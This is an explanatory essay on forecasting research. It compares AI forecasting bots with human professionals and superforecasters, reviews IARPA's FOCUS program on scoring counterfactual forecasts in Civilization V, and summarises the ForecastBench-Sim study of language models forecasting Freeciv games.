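The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are programs that search for news and pass it to language models. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, where 0 would be a draw. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, this is like giving the correct answer a probability of 49% when the professionals give it 60%. On 99 questions in spring 2026, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to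 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of −0.26 for summer 2026, again too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots, many of them weak, did worse than a few good ones, scoring −12.08.

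Other comparisons also show that AI systems and human forecasters are now close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems went on to finish first and second in the cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

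SAGE's weights would make no sense for such systems, because a model that performs about as well as ten professionals together should have much more influence than eight average Mechanical Turk workers. How much people can still add depends on whether their errors differ from the model's, and language models may complement people less well than ARIMA did. A time-series model doesn't use the crowd's forecasts, but a language model can find them online and repeat them, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns. It would then look as accurate as the crowd, but combining the two would count the same opinions twice. The paper recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, much as the first GF Challenge gave no points for copying it.

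*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining human and machine forecasts, finds that combining them often improves accuracy. It also finds that two of HFC's problems remain unsolved: how to get people to trust machines the right amount, and how to handle forecasts that share the same errors.

Language models seem to influence people more than SAGE's charts did. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 991 participants an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that could discuss a question and suggest probabilities. These participants forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than a control group with a weaker assistant that offered no forecasts. Unlike the SAGE team, the researchers found no consistent sign that the benefit depended on a person's skill. But the experiment used only six questions, and even an assistant designed to be overconfident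 helped, so the quality of the advice may not have been the main cause. The result also doesn't show that a person and a language model together forecast better than the language model alone. That comparison hardly mattered in 2019, when a model roughly matched an average person, but the bots of 2026 are harder to beat than people with a weaker assistant.

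## Can forecasts of what would have happened be scored?

Researchers can score such forecasts in a simulated world, because a simulation, unlike history, can be rerun with one thing changed. IARPA's FOCUS program scored hundreds of people's forecasts this way, but IARPA seems to have published no figures on their accuracy. There is also little evidence that skill at forecasting a simulation carries over to real events.

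IARPA's interest came from the way intelligence agencies study their failures. After a bad forecast, reviewers may conclude that analysts would have got it right if they had double-checked their assumptions or considered more hypotheses. That conclusion rests on a counterfactual forecast, a judgment of how likely an outcome would have been if a past circumstance had been different. The conclusion may then become a lesson and eventually standard practice. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) told prospective bidders that hardly anyone had measured how accurate such forecasts are, and that there was little evidence that the resulting lessons were right. IARPA's later summary of the program went further, calling best practices based on experience "generally ineffective" without citing the research behind this.

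HFC could score any forecast once the question's deadline had passed, but a counterfactual has no outcome to wait for, so people can disagree about it forever. In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Philip Tetlock, whose team had won ACE, gave the end of the Cold War as an example. Conservatives thought that without Ronald Reagan the conflict would have continued, while liberals thought it would have ended in much the same way. Tetlock compared such arguments to a clinical trial in which the researchers make up the control group's results.

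### Rerunning a game

Suppose that in a computer game, Blue spends its gold on a library at turn 100, and Red captures Blue's capital by turn 150. Would the capital have survived if Blue had bought city walls instead? The organizers can find out:

1. Load the game as it stood at turn 100.
2. Replace the library with walls and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the computer players continue to turn 150, and repeat this many times, since their choices are partly random.

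If the capital survives in 70 of 100 reruns, the right answer is about 70%. A forecaster who says p when the true frequency is q will have an average Brier score of

2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The first part comes from chance in the game, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's error. If q is 70%, someone who says 60% scores 0.44 on average, someone who says 90% scores 0.50, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still scores 0.42.

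With only one rerun, the capital would survive 70% of the time, and the forecaster who said 90% would then score 0.02, against 0.32 for the one who said 60%. The worse forecaster would win 70% of the time. Real-world forecasting tournaments have this problem on every question, because each question has only one outcome, and they can reduce it only by asking many questions. A simulation can remove the problem from a single question by rerunning the same situation many times.

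To draw a lesson, the organizers would also have to rerun the original game without the walls. If the capital survives in 65 of 100 such runs, the walls raised its chances by only five percentage points, and Blue lost mostly through bad luck. A reviewer who saw only the original game could easily have concluded that the library was a disastrous mistake.

Unlike an ordinary conditional forecast, a counterfactual forecast is made by someone who knows what actually happened. A conditional forecaster would see the game only up to turn 100 and estimate the capital's chances if Blue were to buy walls. A counterfactual forecaster would also know that Red attacked and won. Knowing this helps because it reveals Red's intentions and how the computer players fight, but it can also mislead, because an outcome that owed much to luck may look inevitable afterwards.

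### What FOCUS asked people to do

One of the simulations in FOCUS was Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight wars over hundreds of turns. Forecasters received a report on a finished game between computer players and estimated how the game would have gone if something had been different. The report showed the whole board throughout the game. In 2019 Tetlock was looking for volunteers who knew Civilization V and could give 20 to 40 hours to a round that August, for modest pay.

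HFC had required machine models, but FOCUS did not allow machine learning, because software could have learned the answers by playing the game millions of times. According to Tetlock, IARPA also hid the game's code from the research teams and did not let them run their own what-if experiments. This put the teams in roughly the position of intelligence analysts, who must work out cause and effect from a single history, although real analysts never have a complete view of events.

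IARPA wanted methods that would take people through a fixed series of steps as they reasoned about a counterfactual. At least three groups seem to have worked on this:

- Charles River Analytics, a research company, led a project called RAMPAGE (Reasoning about Multiple Paths and Alternatives to Generate Effective Forecasts). In Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum*, the company valued it at $4.5 million and named the University of Maryland, Georgia Tech and Michigan Technological University among its partners. The project aimed to stop analysts from fixing on the course that events actually took and to help them generate alternatives.
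- Tetlock and Barbara Mellers formed Good Judgment Project 2.0 with some of the superforecasters from ACE, as Mellers explained in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.
- Raytheon BBN, which had also led an HFC team, worked with Kairos Research and Wright State University on a method called IMPACT. Their published account does not name FOCUS, but it describes a counterfactual forecasting competition under an IARPA contract whose number is two away from that of RAMPAGE.

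IARPA had hoped to start FOCUS in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. Tetlock was describing early observations in mid-2019, and in March 2020 he said that one more round, the fifth, remained. IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* still listed FOCUS as current research in December 2020.

### The published results

The only accuracy figures that seem to be public come from the Raytheon BBN group. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, put participants into teams of three and trained them for an hour on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. After three hours of training on IMPACT, each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions, six on each of three counterfactual scenarios.

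IMPACT had three steps. Participants first studied the background material, including what had happened in the original run and in similar cases. Each then built a causal model with at least five factors, marked the direction and strength of each factor's effect, and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Finally, the team discussed its disagreements, and each member revised their own forecast.

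Widmer and colleagues tested ten ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best method included each person's earlier forecast as well as the final one, and improved the team's score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Including the earlier forecast can help, even though people should know more by the end, because a person's two forecasts contain partly different errors. The participants had also done most of their analysis before making the first forecast.

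Giving more weight to people who had followed the process closely improved the score by 0.0052, while giving more weight to those their teammates had the most confidence in worsened it by 0.0034.

These differences are very small. Widmer and colleagues do not name the scoring rule, but if the differences are in Brier points, the largest gain is about a fifth of SAGE's lead over its control group in HFC. They also don't report the number of teams or any measure of statistical uncertainty, so the ranking of the ten methods could be largely chance. Most importantly, they compared only ways of combining forecasts made with IMPACT. To learn whether IMPACT itself helps, they would have needed a second group that answered the same questions without it.

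That comparison would also have addressed IARPA's original concern more directly than any reconstruction of a past failure. To test whether analysts would have done better with another method, researchers can randomly assign the two methods and compare the scores, as the SAGE team did with its training course. FOCUS was well suited to such experiments, and its teams may have run them. In its summary, IARPA claims that the program helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but it gives no scores, comparison group or account of which methods worked. The public record therefore shows how FOCUS scored forecasts, but there isn't enough published evidence to tell whether the program improved them.

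### Does the skill carry over to real events?

Tetlock called this "the really big question" about the program, since intelligence agencies do not care who is best at forecasting Civilization V. His case for the game was that, as in the real world, many causes interact and feed back on one another, some moves cannot be undone, and chance plays a part. Methods that help people reason about one such system might help with another.

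An early observation from FOCUS gives this some support. Tetlock reported that some people who knew Civilization V very well did not forecast accurately, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. Unlike expertise in the game, a habit of starting from statistical patterns is useful elsewhere. But Tetlock gave no numbers and described the research as still in progress.

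Methods that work in a game may also work less well on real events. Tetlock says people invent real-world counterfactuals that suit their politics, but hardly anyone has a political stake in a game question such as whether Blue should have built walls. If this bias causes much of the error in real counterfactuals, a method could work well in a game and still not improve a review of the Iraq war.

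In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), Tetlock proposed an indirect test. Nobody can check whether relations with Russia would be friendlier if NATO had not admitted the Baltic states in 2004. But people's views on this are likely to correlate with their forecasts of, for example, how Russia would respond to more arms sales to Ukraine, and researchers can score those forecasts if the sales go ahead. If people who hold one view of the past consistently make better conditional forecasts, that view becomes more plausible. The inference is weak, though, because good forecasters might share a belief about the past for reasons unrelated to its truth. Tetlock also expected better counterfactual reasoning to reduce disagreement between political camps, but less disagreement would not show that their views were correct.

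FOCUS had one opportunity to compare simulated events with real ones. In March 2020 Tetlock said that the team was running a small forecasting tournament on COVID-19, and that simple extrapolation of past trends was proving hard to beat. Tetlock added that the skill lay in knowing when a trend would speed up, slow down or turn. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, says that its member Juan Cambeiro came first in "IARPA's FOCUS Tournament on COVID-19 forecasting". It also lists two members who placed fourth and seventh in a COVID-19 tournament run by Good Judgment Project 2.0, which may have been the same event.

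These were ordinary forecasts of the future, so the tournament did not test counterfactual reasoning. Its results could still have shown whether people who did well on the simulations also forecast the pandemic well, provided enough of them took part in both. No such comparison seems to have been published.

### A similar test for AI models

More recent evidence on the link between simulated and real forecasting comes from AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modeled on the Civilization series. A model reads about 300 lines of text and tables describing a game at turn 60, then forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The main test had 4,655 yes/no questions, such as whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The questions all came from 11 games, and one conquest could settle many of them at once, so they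 provide much less independent evidence than 4,655 unrelated questions would.

Lee and colleagues ranked 30 models by their scores on these questions and compared the ranking with one based on real-world questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 30 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210. The real-world set included only questions that could be settled automatically from published data series, so the comparison provides little evidence about questions on coups or treaties.

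Even a high correlation would not show that practice in a simulation improves real forecasts, which is what FOCUS needed. The models' ranking in Freeciv had a similar correlation, 0.48, with a general index of AI capability. More capable models may do better at both tasks without practice at one improving the other.

ForecastBench-Sim also includes what-if questions. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the altered game continue. All nine models they examined in detail made forecasts that were closer, on average, to the altered game's outcome when they knew about the change. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (higher is worse) was nearly the same with an "if" clause that changed nothing (0.165) as without one (0.169). It rose to 0.360 with the switch to a republic, so the model was clearly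 responding to the change, but not necessarily judging its effects well.

These questions are conditional forecasts, because the models did not know how the original game ended. Lee and colleagues scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck affects every result, as it does in real tournaments. They suggest repeating each game many times in future work.

The human pilot had only ten participants, who answered 24 questions about two games by dividing probability among five ranges. Their combined forecast had an average error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly, so as a group they did no better than someone who knew nothing about the games. But they were members of the general public who had been given a long, unfamiliar report, whereas FOCUS trained its forecasters for hours before they answered any questions.
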